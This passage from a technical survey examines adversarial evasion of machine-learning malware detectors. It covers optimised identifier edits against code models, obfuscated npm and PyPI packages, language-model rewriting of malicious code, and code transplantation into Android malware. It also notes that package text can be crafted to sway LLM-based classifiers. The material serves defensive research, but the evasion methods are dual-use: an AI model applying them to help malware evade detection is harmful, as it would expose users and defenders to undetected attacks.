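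|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | def | – | b | = | 0 | – | r | = | b | + | 5 | – |
| z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P′ | def | – | world | = | 0 | – | r | = | world | + | 5 | set |

The variable b is now called "world", and a new last line prints "set". The function still computes the same values, but in this illustration the network's prediction changes from "foo" to "delete".

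The general formula is

P′ = (1 − z)P + zu,

where the multiplication applies to each position separately. Every zᵢ is 0 or 1, and at most k sites may be selected. Every uᵢ is a token vector with a single 1, like those that encode the program. If zᵢ is 0, position i keeps its original token Pᵢ. If zᵢ is 1, the original token disappears and uᵢ takes its place. At position 3 the formula gives (1 − 1) × b + 1 × world, which is "world".

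The formula alone does not guarantee a working program. The list of sites has to exclude keywords such as "def" and treat all occurrences of a name as one site, so that they change together. The attacker also has to avoid new names that clash with existing ones. The budget k is meant to limit the number of sites changed, not the number of 1s in z. These differ in this example, which has three 1s but only two edits.

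Trying every combination is impossible even for short functions. With 30 sites, a budget of five and a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, there are 142,506 ways to choose five sites and 10²⁰ ways to fill them.

### Searching with fractions

Srikant and colleagues therefore use relaxation, as the attacks on Windows imports did, and let each entry of z and u take any value from 0 to 1 during the search. Suppose z₃ is 0.7 and u₃ gives a weight of 0.6 to "world", 0.3 to "hello" and 0.1 to "set". Position 3 of P′ is then 30% "b", 42% "world", 21% "hello" and 7% "set". No program contains such a mixture, but a network can process it by averaging the learned vectors of the four tokens in these proportions. The attacker can then compute how the loss changes with each entry of z and u.

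A gradient step can produce values that break the constraints. Projection replaces them with the closest values that satisfy the constraints. Suppose the budget is one and a step gives the five sites the values 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0 and −0.1. Subtracting 0.25 from each and setting negative results to 0 gives 0.65, 0.35, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The program finds the amount to subtract by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible amounts. A similar subtraction makes the token weights at each position add up to exactly 1, as they must. No constraint links the sites to the tokens, so the projection splits into many small problems that are quick to solve.

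Finally, the attacker must turn the fractions back into whole tokens. Srikant and colleagues treat the fractions as probabilities and sample from them, much as random rounding does for imports. In the example, the attack would select the first site with probability 65% and the second with probability 35%. Independent draws meet the budget only on average. Here they would select both sites about 23% of the time, and the attacker would have to reject those results.

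Optimising both choices at once is difficult because the formula multiplies z by u. The gradient for the tokens at a site contains the factor zᵢ, so if zᵢ is 0.01, the gradient provides very little guidance on what to write there. A good site can also look useless because its current token is a poor choice. Srikant and colleagues found that updating z and u together could leave the search stuck at a mediocre solution.

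In Python, with five sites, alternating between sites and tokens gave better results than optimising them jointly. The attack first improves the choice of sites while the tokens stay fixed, then improves the tokens while the sites stay fixed. Each round takes about twice as much computation as a joint update, but the alternating search reached its best result in three rounds, while the joint search needed nearly ten.

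The loss is also jagged, so the slope at one point can be a poor guide to the overall trend. Suppose that the slopes at five neighbouring points are −2, −1, +4, −3 and −3. An attacker who happens to be at the third point would conclude that the loss is rising, but the average slope is −1. Smoothing replaces the loss at a point with its average over small random shifts:

ℓ_smooth(z, u) = average of ℓ(z + μξ, u + μτ),

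where ξ and τ are random vectors no longer than 1 and μ is 0.01. Srikant and colleagues average over ten shifts, and shift only u because that helped most. The certificates for random deletion also rely on a technique called randomised smoothing, but there it averages a detector's decisions to protect it. Here it only makes the attacker's search easier.

### What the edits achieved

The table shows the success rates for Python and Java. The earlier method, by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, optimises the tokens but picks the sites at random.

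| Attack | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Earlier method | 19.87% | 37.50% | 22.93% | 33.16% |
| Joint search | 23.32% | 41.95% | 23.26% | 33.65% |
| Alternating search | 23.16% | 43.53% | 25.95% | 33.41% |
| Joint search, smoothed | 23.95% | 48.70% | 26.71% | 38.30% |
| Alternating search, smoothed | 30.25% | 51.68% | 29.08% | 40.53% |

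Random edits had no effect, even at five sites. Random imports and random bytes also did little against malware detectors, so the attacker has to choose edits carefully in all these settings.

Smoothing strengthened Srikant and colleagues' attack more than site selection did, although they present site selection as one of the two keys to a strong attack. With one site in Python, the alternating search improved on the earlier method by 3.3 percentage points, and smoothing added another 7.1. With five sites in Java, better site selection added only a quarter of a point, and smoothing added 7.1. They did not combine smoothing with randomly chosen sites, so it is unclear how much smoothing could achieve alone.

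The network predicts a function's name as a sequence of tokens, and these percentages are the share of tokens that it got right before the edits and wrong afterwards. If the correct name is "get file size" and the prediction changes from that to "get user size", the attack has succeeded on one token out of three, or 33%. A rate of 51.68% therefore does not mean that the attack misled the network on about half of the functions. These rates are not comparable with the evasion rates in earlier sections, because a malware detector gives each program a single label, so an attack on it either succeeds or fails.

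The test also covered only functions whose full names the network had predicted correctly, about 2,800 in Python and 2,300 in Java, so the results describe its behaviour on the functions where it performed best. Its F1 score on all the Python test functions was only about 34 out of 100.

Larger budgets brought diminishing returns. In Python, the strongest attack succeeded on about 50% of tokens with five sites and about 60% with 20.

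Adversarial training also helped here. Srikant and colleagues used the same min-max approach as for Windows imports, training on programs altered by their own strongest attack. This cut that attack's one-site success rate in Python from 30.25% to 13.75%, while training against the earlier method cut it only to 19.11%. Training against the stronger attack also protected better against the earlier method, which then succeeded 12.73% of the time, compared with 17.99% after training against the earlier method itself.

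Models of code have become far more capable since then, but many remain easy to mislead. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, found that behaviour-preserving edits could hide at least 87% of the security flaws that five of six language models had detected, while random edits hid far fewer.

### Renaming, compilation and normalisation

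An attack on source code matters for malware only if it changes what the detector reads. Compiling source code into machine instructions usually discards the names of local variables, so a detector that reads the compiled file may receive exactly the same bytes whatever those names were. An optimising compiler may also remove inserted code that has no effect. Android apps keep some of the names in their code, so renaming those can still change the detector's input.

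Programs in JavaScript and Python usually reach their users as source code, so the names reach the detector too. The defender can still remove them. Normalisation rewrites every program in a standard form before the detector reads it, for instance by replacing local names with numbered placeholders. Both versions of the example function then begin in the same way:

```
v1 = 0
v2 = v1 + 5
```

Normalising names guarantees that renaming a variable cannot affect the result, however well the attacker chooses the name. Adversarial training does not guarantee this. But normalisation does not remove an inserted print statement, and it discards any useful information in the names.

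In a related experiment, Srikant and colleagues trained a network on Python programs with variable and parameter names masked, which lowered its F1 score only from 33.7 to 30.9. The strongest attack, when limited to one site, still succeeded on 31.4% of tokens. When they also masked the names in the test programs, the success rate with five sites was largely unchanged. Masking was not enough because it closed off only two of the kinds of edit available to the attacker.

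Recent work on malicious packages uses much more extensive normalisation. A package is reusable code that developers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. *CASHEWS* (Noirot Ferrand, Adei and colleagues, 2026) prepares npm files for detectors that use a language model to classify code as malicious or benign. It decodes hidden text, separates bundled modules, removes code that cannot affect sensitive operations and shortens very long names and values. Long values can make a file too large for the model and may also contain text intended to influence the classification.

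The test covered 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, 166 of them malicious. Without preprocessing, most combinations of model and detector could process only about 70% of the files. Preprocessing, together with a fallback that sends only the three most suspicious parts of any file that is still too large, raised this to between 98.8% and 100%. With a single prompt to DeepSeek V4 Flash, the share of malware missed fell from 34.3% to 15.7%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 0.9%.

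These results are better evidence about the effect of file size than about the effect of misleading code. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues count every unread file as benign, so a detector misses less malware when it can read more files. Without the fallback, coverage and detection generally improved by similar amounts, roughly ten percentage points. However, in one case they describe, decoding changed a model's verdict on code it had already been able to read. The model first classified an obfuscated file as a legitimate commercial library, but after decoding it detected that the code was sending system details and licence credentials to an outside address.

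Removing code risks losing malicious features. *Taint-Based Code Slicing for LLMs-based Malicious NPM Package Detection* (2025) describes a method that keeps only code connected to a list of sensitive functions. The method shortened the input by 99.75% on average and retained 73.7% of the malicious features, but 44% of the extracts were empty. The study concludes that deobfuscation has to come first, because the method cannot follow calls whose targets become known only when the program runs. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues deal with this by keeping the original code whenever their analysis finds no sensitive operation in it.

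Another approach is to undo the obfuscation with a language model. *Breaking Obfuscation* (2025) does this for JavaScript and then classifies a graph of the recovered code. A language model might handle patterns that fixed decoding rules don't cover, but it can also reconstruct the code wrongly.

### Detecting obfuscated packages

Most attackers do not use obfuscation. In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 6,420 malicious packages and found no evasion technique in 80.3% of them. The share using one fell from 37.8% in the years up to 2020 to 22.1% in 2024 and 2025. They attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication, which allows simple attacks to work. Fleshman and colleagues similarly argue that attackers have little reason to go beyond the easiest method that succeeds.

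Where attackers did use obfuscation, some detectors performed much worse. Attackers had disguised the text strings in the code of 541 packages. Two classifiers based on statistical features and one based on a small language model each caught at most 26.6% of these, compared with 59% to 66% of all malicious packages. The obfuscated packages may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the disguised strings may not explain the whole gap.

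Another tool, which flags any package that uses certain sensitive functions, caught 86.0% of the packages with disguised strings. Guo and colleagues explain that it looks for function calls regardless of the names the attacker chose. But it also flagged about 86% of the benign packages in the study, so it did not distinguish this malware from harmless software. IntelGuard, which gives a language model descriptions of known attacks to compare with the code, had more convincing results. Its detection rate averaged 81.3% across eight evasion techniques, and it flagged only 1.5% of benign packages.

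Malicious packages that combined two or three obfuscation techniques escaped more detectors than packages with one, but those with four or more were the easiest to detect, because heavily disguised code looks unusual. One classifier's detection rate fell from 87% for malicious packages from 2021 to 39% for those from 2023, as attackers moved to short, plain code that resembled ordinary packages.

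Benign packages also use obfuscation, often to protect commercial code, so a fair test has to include obfuscated benign packages. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) did this for Python by running the same obfuscation tool on 1,050 malicious and 1,019 benign packages. A random forest that had detected 78.05% of ordinary malware detected only 46.88% of the obfuscated malware. The language model GPT-4.1, used on its own, detected almost all of the obfuscated malware, but its overall accuracy fell from 96.72% to 68.58% because it wrongly flagged 637 of the obfuscated benign packages, compared with 115 of about 2,400 ordinary benign packages.

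GPT-4.1 apparently treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malice, so it would have looked almost perfectly robust if the study had obfuscated only the malware. The study's own detector, PyGuard, translates code into a sequence of actions, such as opening a connection or reading a file, and compares the sequence with known patterns. Renaming variables and disguising strings do not change the order of these actions, and PyGuard's accuracy fell only from 99.50% to 98.28%. However, the obfuscation tool did not tailor its changes to any detector, so the test does not show how PyGuard would perform against an attacker who optimised the edits to evade it.

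*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested optimised edits by an attacker who could see a detector's scores and combined several kinds of obfuscation to lower them. With thresholds that flagged 1% of benign packages, the paper's best detector caught 95.27% of ordinary malicious packages but only 24.30% of the altered ones. A random forest's detection rate fell from 90.54% to 12.10%.

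Adversarial training raised the best detector's detection rate on altered packages from 24.30% to 86.81%, even though the attacker optimised a new set of packages against the retrained detector. The detection rate on ordinary malware stayed at about 95%. But the test used only unaltered benign packages, so it could not show whether the detector had learned to treat obfuscation as a sign of malware, as GPT-4.1 seemed to.

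The benefit was much smaller on real packages. Montaruli and colleagues monitored 122,398 releases on PyPI over 80 days. Of 354 known malicious packages, the retrained detector found 246 and the original found 242. The retrained detector caught six more obfuscated packages but two fewer plain ones. Only about a quarter of the malicious packages the two detectors found contained any of the obfuscation used in training, which limited how much the training could help.

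Even this small gain depended on how much altered malware went into the training data. Montaruli and colleagues tried ten amounts, from 10% to 100% of the packages they had generated, and only the 20% version found more malware than the original detector. The 100% version found just 146 malicious packages. The 20% version's small lead could have been luck, because they picked that version using the same 80 days of data. A later test over another 37 days is better evidence. After both detectors had also trained on the first period's data, the adversarially trained one found 180 of 216 malicious packages and the other found 167.

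Some detectors may need no special training against the obfuscation that is common today. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that most malicious PyPI packages disguise mainly the values they pass to functions, which leaves the function calls visible to its detector. It acknowledges that more complex obfuscation remains a problem.

### Rewriting by language models

Attackers can also search with a language model, which needs no gradient and proposes ordinary code directly, so they don't have to convert fractional tokens back into code as they would in a relaxation-based attack. The model can change what the program does by mistake, so someone has to check its output.

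In December 2024, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an early test in *Now You See Me, Now You Don’t*. The researchers used a language model to rewrite a few hundred malicious JavaScript samples and discarded any version whose behaviour changed. The rewriting changed the verdict of Unit 42's own detector from malicious to benign 88% of the time. The rewritten scripts also looked more natural than code from a standard obfuscation tool, because their text was about as random as that of the originals.

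Unit 42 then retrained the detector on 10,000 rewritten samples, all derived from malware dating from 2021 or earlier. Its detection rate on real samples from 2022 onwards rose by 10%. This test on later malware shows that retraining helped beyond the rewritten samples. But Unit 42 doesn't report the original detection rate or the number of false alarms, so the gain is hard to judge.

*Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that represent an Android app as a graph, with a node for each function and a link wherever one function calls another. Each node carries a numerical summary of its function's code. The classifiers predict an app's family, not just whether it is malicious, so a wrong answer does not always mean that malware has passed as harmless.

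One such classifier identified the correct malware family for 94.7% of ordinary test apps. Its accuracy was 34% on 100 test apps whose functions a language model had rewritten. Even when the rewritten apps came from its training data, it identified the family correctly for only 48%.

Tran and colleagues tried to prepare classifiers for this by adding altered apps to the training data. The simplest method removes functions from the graph at random. The most successful one uses a language model to reorganise groups of related functions, concentrating on those that most influence the classifier. To make the test harder, they used a different language model for the attack. The table shows the percentage of apps that each classifier assigned to the right family.

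| Added to the training data | Real apps unlike the training data | Rewritten training apps | Rewritten test apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.7 | 48 | 34 |
| Graphs with functions removed at random | 58.5 | 63 | 39 |
| Graphs reorganised by a language model | 64.4 | 70 | 44 |

Retraining with the language model raised accuracy on rewritten test apps by ten percentage points, but the classifier still misclassified more than half of them. Random removal, which needs no language model and does not correspond to a meaningful change to a program, achieved half that gain. The test had only 100 apps, so the two methods differ by five apps. The improvement on real apps, from 57.7% to 64.4%, is more useful evidence because it does not depend on one rewriting model.

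The low accuracy on rewritten apps may also exaggerate the threat. Tran and colleagues instructed the language models to preserve each function's behaviour, but they never rebuilt or ran the apps. Some rewritten functions may no longer do what the originals did, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from programs that would not work.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection* (2026) studied malicious scripts that attackers inject into web pages. It ran obfuscated versions in a browser to check their behaviour, then trained a language model on those that passed. The training helped, but the model still had difficulty producing obfuscated scripts that behaved like the originals. Adding the working scripts to a detector's training data changed the detector's performance very little, because they made up only a small part of the data.

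## From feature vectors to working Android apps

Grosse and colleagues altered feature vectors without rebuilding any apps, and Tran and colleagues never ran the apps that their language models had rewritten. Neither study could show that an attacker would get malware that evades the detector and still works. In 2020, Pierazzi and colleagues tried to produce such malware by inserting code from benign apps into malicious ones. Every app they managed to build evaded detection, but a re-evaluation in 2026 found that apps made this way often stop behaving like the originals.

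### From a vector back to an app

A feature vector records very little about an app. A 1 may mean that the app calls a certain function, but it doesn't show where the call is, what values the function receives or what the app does with the result, so nobody can reconstruct an app from its vector.

To turn a 0 into a 1 in a real app, the attacker has to supply the missing details. A function call may need a permission, a class that the app doesn't yet have, and further calls to prepare its inputs. The detector may have features for all of these. Pierazzi and colleagues call the features that change in this way side-effect features. If x is the original vector, δ the change the attacker wanted and η the side effects, the altered app has the vector

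x + δ + η.

The attacker can use the gradient to choose δ, but η depends on how the program works, so η can raise or lower the malware score. Appending bytes to a Windows file avoids this problem if the detector reads only raw bytes.

### An edit that cancels itself

Suppose a linear detector labels an app malware when its score is 0 or more. Features 1, 2 and 3 have weights of −0.9, −0.5 and +0.9. App X is malicious, has none of these features and scores 0.4. An attacker who edits only the feature vector can add feature 1, which lowers the score to −0.5.

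To alter the real app, the attacker needs code that contains the feature. Suppose two code fragments are available. Fragment A contains feature 1 but can't work without code that also has feature 3, while fragment B contains only feature 2. The table also includes app Y, a second malicious app that scores 0.4 but already has feature 3.

| Fragment | Features it contains | Score expected from the intended feature | Actual score, app X | Actual score, app Y |
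|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 3 | −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.5 |
| B | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The same fragment can succeed in one app and fail in another. In app X, fragment A fails because it also adds feature 3, which cancels its whole benefit. Fragment B succeeds there, although it looks weaker than A. In app Y, fragment A works as expected because the app already had feature 3.

For a linear detector, the attacker can calculate a fragment's effect on an app by adding the weights of the features that the fragment contains and the app lacks. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) extend this to other detectors by putting the effects of all available edits in a matrix E, with one column per edit and one row per feature. If g is the gradient with respect to the features, then gE gives the rate of change for each edit, including its side effects. In the example, the columns for app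 X are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0), so the rates are 0 for fragment A and −0.5 for fragment B.

This only works if the attacker knows the side effects before making the edit. Pierazzi and colleagues consider it generally infeasible to calculate them exactly, because the supporting code depends on the app that receives it. Scano and colleagues found that they could fill in the matrix for DREBIN's features when each edit was small. The two positions are compatible because a large fragment with many dependencies has many more side effects to predict than a small change.

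### Four constraints on a real attack

Pierazzi and colleagues define a valid attack on a program by four constraints. The first is available transformations, the changes that the attacker can make to the program itself. Their Android attack can only add code. The available changes and their side effects determine which feature vectors the attacker can reach.

The second constraint, preserved semantics, requires the altered program to still do what the original did. Pierazzi and colleagues consider semantics preserved if both programs give the same result on every test in a chosen set of automated tests. A program can therefore meet the constraint for one set of tests and fail it for a stricter one.

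The third constraint, plausibility, requires that the altered program look genuine to a person who inspects it. For example, a function call whose result the program never uses might expose the attack. Pierazzi and colleagues expect people to check plausibility by hand and automated tests to check behaviour.

The last constraint is robustness to preprocessing. Before classifying a program, a defender might remove code that can never run or declarations that nothing uses, and an attack meets the constraint if their removal leaves the altered program unchanged. Pierazzi and colleagues argue that the additions in the 2016 DREBIN study would not meet it, because a defender could easily find and remove unused permissions and declarations of classes that don't exist. Their extended version of 2025 renames the constraint "absent artifacts", which emphasizes the traces left by editing.

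Scano and colleagues accept only the first two constraints as strict requirements. They object that nobody has tested plausibility on human analysts, and that an attacker evading an automatic detector doesn't necessarily have to fool a person. They also argue that removing unreachable code is difficult and error-prone, and that no machine-learning malware detector does it.

Their first objection is reasonable for a detector that works alone, but less so when analysts review a sample of what it lets through. Their second objection reflects current practice more than a technical limit. The preprocessing that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues built for JavaScript packages already removes code that cannot affect sensitive operations, and an attack that works only while nobody does the same for Android may not work for long.

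### Transplanting code from benign apps

Code transplantation takes a piece of code and its dependencies from one program and inserts them into another. Software engineers developed it to move useful functions between programs automatically. Pierazzi and colleagues used it to give malware the features of benign apps.

They first built a collection of code fragments. For each of the features that counted most strongly towards a benign classification, they looked for apps that had it and extracted the surrounding code. They then inserted each fragment into an almost empty app to see which features it added. They discarded the fragments that raised the malware score overall, even though the feature each was chosen for lowered it.

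The attack is greedy, like the one from 2016, but it ranks whole fragments instead of single features. For each malicious app, it adds fragments in order of the combined effect of their features on the score until the detector would label the app benign. It also limits new permissions, because early trials had added conspicuously many. The inserted code never runs because it sits behind a condition that is always false, though program analysis has difficulty recognising this.

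The experiment used 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018, with about a third set aside for testing. The targets were the original linear DREBIN detector and the version with capped weights that Demontis and colleagues proposed, both with 10,000 features. Of the 5,952 malicious test apps, the original detector caught 5,330 and the capped one 4,108. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked only the apps that each detector had caught.

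The attack had two goals. The easier one was only to get the malware's score across the threshold, while the harder one was to make it as low as the scores of typical benign apps.

| Detector | Goal | Transplantation completed | Evasion rate among completed apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Cross the threshold | 89.5% | 100% |
| Ordinary | Typical benign score | 85.0% | 100% |
| Capped weights | Cross the threshold | 80.4% | 100% |
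| Capped weights | Typical benign score | 73.3% | 100% |

The 100% evasion rates exclude apps that the transplantation software failed to produce. If those counted as failed attacks, the rates would drop to the percentages in the third column. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the failures to bugs in a research prototype and see no theoretical obstacle to the attack. They are probably right about the theory, but the completion rate falls as the task gets harder, so such bugs would hinder an attacker most against the more resistant detector.

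Capping the weights gave little protection. The cap forced the attacker to add more features, as intended, but the altered apps did not become much more unusual and stayed within the normal range for benign apps on most of the statistics the researchers checked. One fragment can bring many features at once, so the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Producing an altered app usually took less than 100 seconds.

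To check that the apps still worked, Pierazzi and colleagues installed and ran each one on an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. They call this a smoke test, a quick check for obvious damage, and acknowledge that it did not explore every path through an app. They expected the malware to work mainly because the attack only adds code, and the added code never runs.

### More side effects than expected

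Scano and colleagues repeated the attack on a different collection of apps, dated from 2014 to 2018. For each detector, they used 100 malicious apps that it had detected. The published software built only four altered apps for the ordinary detector and none for the capped one. After they repaired it, the attack evaded both detectors every time. They also compared the number of features changed in the rebuilt apps with the number estimated in advance and the number changed by an attack that edited the vectors directly.

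| Average number of changed features | Ordinary detector | Capped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Vector edited directly | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Transplantation, estimated in advance | 5.0 | 13.3 |
| Transplantation, measured in the rebuilt app | 20.7 | 26.6 |

The estimates included the features in the fragments but missed those in the supporting classes that the software imported with them. The attack on vectors could also remove features, so an attacker who can only add features might need more changes than the first row shows.

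When the attacker edits the feature vector directly, evading the detector with capped weights takes about six times as many changes as evading the ordinary one. In the rebuilt apps, it takes less than a third more. This supports the point that counting changed features exaggerates how much capped weights help, because most of the changes in a real app are by-products.

The gap between estimated and measured features also matters for studies that rely on estimates. Herzog and colleagues, for example, test their detector on the recorded effects of each fragment instead of on rebuilt apps, so their tests may leave out some features that a real transplantation would add.

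### Comparing what the apps do

Scano and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated their success because their tests were too weak. Some checked only that an altered app could be installed, and others only that it started without crashing. Much malware works in the background, so an app can open normally even after an edit has disabled its malicious part.

Their own test compares an altered app with its original in three steps:

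1. From the original app, draw up a list of Android functions to monitor, limited to those that matter for security or behaviour, such as storage and network functions.
2. Run the original on a real phone while a program works through its screens in a fixed order, and record errors and calls to the monitored functions.
3. Reset the phone and do the same with the altered app.

The record of calls is called an execution trace. An altered app passes if it runs without fatal errors, the inserted code does not execute, and its trace includes every monitored function in the original's trace. Each run lasted four minutes. The tests used a real phone because many malicious apps behave differently when they detect an emulator. The 2020 test used an emulator, which is a further weakness.

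They applied the test to Pierazzi and colleagues' attack, before and after repairs, and to two other Android attacks, ADE (2020) and AdvDroidZero (2023). Because running the apps takes time, they used samples of 50 for the last two columns where enough apps were available.

| Attack | Rebuilt and installed | Ran without fatal errors | Matching traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplantation, as published | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
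| Transplantation, first repair | 100 of 100 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Transplantation, second repair | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

After the first repair, every transplanted app installed, but none of those tested ran because Android rejected faulty supporting classes at startup. The second repair removed these classes, and all 50 apps then ran, but only 32 had matching traces. The paper's text gives this number as 38, so the functional rate is either 64% or 76%. With a sample of 50, the margin of error on the lower figure is about 13 percentage points in each direction.

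The zeros are hard to reconcile with the original study, which reported running its altered apps. Software versions may explain the conflict. Scano and colleagues found that the attack was very sensitive to the versions of its tools, and they tested it on Android 11, which Google released after the 2020 experiment. Apps that fail on Android 11 may have started on an older version. The mismatched traces after both repairs are better evidence against the original claim, because the apps did run by then.

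ADE's result comes from altered apps its authors had released, because its software produced no working apps from the new data. Many of ADE's and AdvDroidZero's failures came from programming errors, such as references to classes missing from the app. The table therefore measures the quality of particular attack programs. It doesn't show that evading a detector inevitably damages an app, and 46 of 50 apps altered by Scano and colleagues' own attack passed the same test.

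The functional rate can change how serious an attack looks. On one dataset, AdvDroidZero got 84% of malicious apps past a DREBIN detector when allowed 40 queries. Scano and colleagues multiply this by the functional rate and estimate that 48% both evaded and worked. This assumes that the apps that evade are as likely to work as the others. If difficult apps need more edits, and each edit can break something, the true figure would be lower.

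### What matching traces can prove

To pass, an altered app must make the same kinds of call as the original during four minutes of automated use. The comparison can't detect damage to code that neither run reached, such as code that runs only on a certain date or after an instruction from the malware's operator. Some of the apps date from 2018, and the servers they depended on may have gone offline since. If the original can no longer do anything malicious, an altered version can pass even if the changes broke its malicious code.

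The test also checks only whether each monitored function appears in the trace. It doesn't compare the order of the calls, the values passed to them or their results, so an altered app could send stolen data to the wrong address and still pass. A stricter comparison would catch some of these cases, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same way.

A test can also fail even though the attack did not break the app. Four of the 50 apps altered by Scano and colleagues' own attack failed. Two of these stopped working even when the researchers took them apart and reassembled them without changes, and the monitoring tool could not record all the calls in the other two. Apps can also behave differently from one run to the next, for instance because they load different advertisements. The paper does not report a comparison of two runs of each unaltered app, which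 would show how often this causes a mismatch. But random variation probably explains few of the failures in the transplanted apps, since the other 46 apps passed after Scano and colleagues' attack.

The test may also be stricter than an attacker needs. Malware often hides inside a working app, such as a game. If the altered version still steals messages but no longer saves the player's scores, its trace may not match. A functional rate of 64% could therefore underestimate how much of the malware still works, while the unreached code could make it an overestimate. A more direct test would define each sample's malicious behaviour in advance and check for it, but an analyst would have to spend time on every app.

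### Whether additions are harmless

The additive rule keeps every original feature in the vector, but it does not guarantee that the program still works. The transplanted apps that failed to start on Android still contained all their original code. A static detector would have classified them the same way whether or not they worked, so a study that checked only the detector's output would have counted them as successful evasions.

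Inserting code that never runs can also change the behaviour of the code around it. In the repaired attack, the app still evaluates the condition that guards the inserted code, and Scano and colleagues attribute the missing calls in some traces to this check. They don't identify the cause of each failure, so their explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

If an Android app declares that it opens PDF files, the phone will offer it to the user whenever they open one. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded declarations of this kind because a user who chose the app could trigger the transplanted code. The 2016 study's assumption that extra declarations do not interfere with an app is therefore reasonable for many declarations but not all.

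Additions are generally safer than removals, but each kind of addition needs its own evidence of safety. The argument is strong for bytes that a program never reads, but much weaker for a block of code with many dependencies.

### Whether vector attacks overstate the threat

Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of Herzog and colleagues' claim that attacks on feature vectors are an upper bound on attacks with real apps. The feature vector of any working app that evades a detector is itself a successful attack in the feature space, so if no permitted vector evades the detector, no permitted app can either.

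Conversely, an evading vector guarantees an evading app only if the attacker can change each feature without affecting the others, while meeting all four constraints. An attacker can do this with the pixels of an image but usually not with the features of an app.

The proof requires the permitted vectors to include everything a real edit can produce. The repaired transplantation changed 20.7 features on average against the ordinary detector, so the 2016 study's budget of 20 would have excluded some of the resulting apps.

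An experiment's evasion rate can understate the threat if the search was weak, or overstate it if some of the evading feature vectors don't correspond to any working app.

Defenders who train on altered vectors face a related problem. Their search may rarely generate vectors like those a real attacker could reach, even if the permitted set contains all of them. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic attacks in three fields. Unrealistic examples are appealing because they are quick to generate. For Windows malware, one took 0.002 seconds, while a realistic one, made by altering an actual program, took 45.3 seconds.

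Training on unrealistic examples helped much more in some fields than in others. For traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers), it raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as 0% on one of them, even though none of the training examples obeyed the rules of real network traffic. In a test on offensive tweets, accuracy under attack rose from 11.6% to 19.2% with unrealistic examples and to 43.2% with realistic ones. For Windows malware, the unrealistic examples did not protect the detector.

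Dyrmishi and colleagues explain this by the direction and size of the changes. In the malware experiment, the unrealistic attacks moved the feature vectors in different directions from the realistic one, and a shorter distance. For botnets, the directions were nearly the same. But they were about as similar for the tweets, where training on unrealistic examples helped much less, so direction alone can't predict whether such examples will be enough.

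*How to Train your Antivirus (2024)* draws the stricter conclusion that defenders should train on every change an attacker can really make to a program and on no others. It warns that training on unrealistic changes can even make a detector more vulnerable. Excluding impossible changes is mostly an engineering problem, but defenders can't be sure they have included every possible one. In the *REPLICANT* experiments, for example, the detectors offered little protection against code fragments left out of their training.

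## Detectors whose score cannot fall when features are added

A monotone detector's malware score never falls when a program gains a feature or more of an existing one, so the defender doesn't have to foresee which additions an attacker will make. This constraint makes the detector miss more malware or raise more false alarms, and estimates of how many more vary widely.

### Why no addition helps

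Let f(x) be the malware score of a feature vector x, and suppose the detector flags every program whose score is at least τ. Write x ≤ y if every entry of y is at least as large as the same entry of x. The detector is monotone if

x ≤ y implies f(x) ≤ f(y).

Now take a malicious program that the detector flags, so that f(x) ≥ τ. Every vector y in the additive set S(x) keeps all the 1s of x, so x ≤ y. It follows that

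f(y) ≥ f(x) ≥ τ,

and the detector flags y as well.

The proof holds for any number of added features and any search method, even if the attacker knows every weight. The certificates for random deletion, in contrast, typically covered at most a few hundred edits. But the proof applies only to malware that the detector already flags, and it gives no guarantee if the attacker can remove features.

The toy linear detector for Android apps had weights of +2.0, −1.2, −0.7, +0.4 and −0.3. Replacing the three negative weights with 0 makes it monotone, and app A then scores at least 2.0 whatever the attacker adds. The constant b must also change. With b = 0, no app could score below 0, so the detector would flag everything. With b = −1.5, an app counts as benign until it has enough features typical of malware. Fleshman and colleagues point out that features typical of benign software can still influence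 training by helping to set this constant, although they no longer affect an individual program's score.

### Building one from non-negative weights

A neuron computes a(w₁x₁ + … + wₘxₘ + b), where a is its activation function. If no weight is negative, raising an input cannot lower the sum. If a is also a non-decreasing function, such as max(0, t), the neuron's output cannot fall either. That output is an input to the next layer, so the same argument applies layer by layer, and the final score cannot fall. The constants b can have any sign because the attacker cannot change them.

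*Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) states this result and notes that a network with some negative weights can also be monotone, for example when two negative weights in succession cancel each other. Non-negative weights are popular because they are easy to enforce. Fleshman and colleagues set any negative weight to 0 after each training step.

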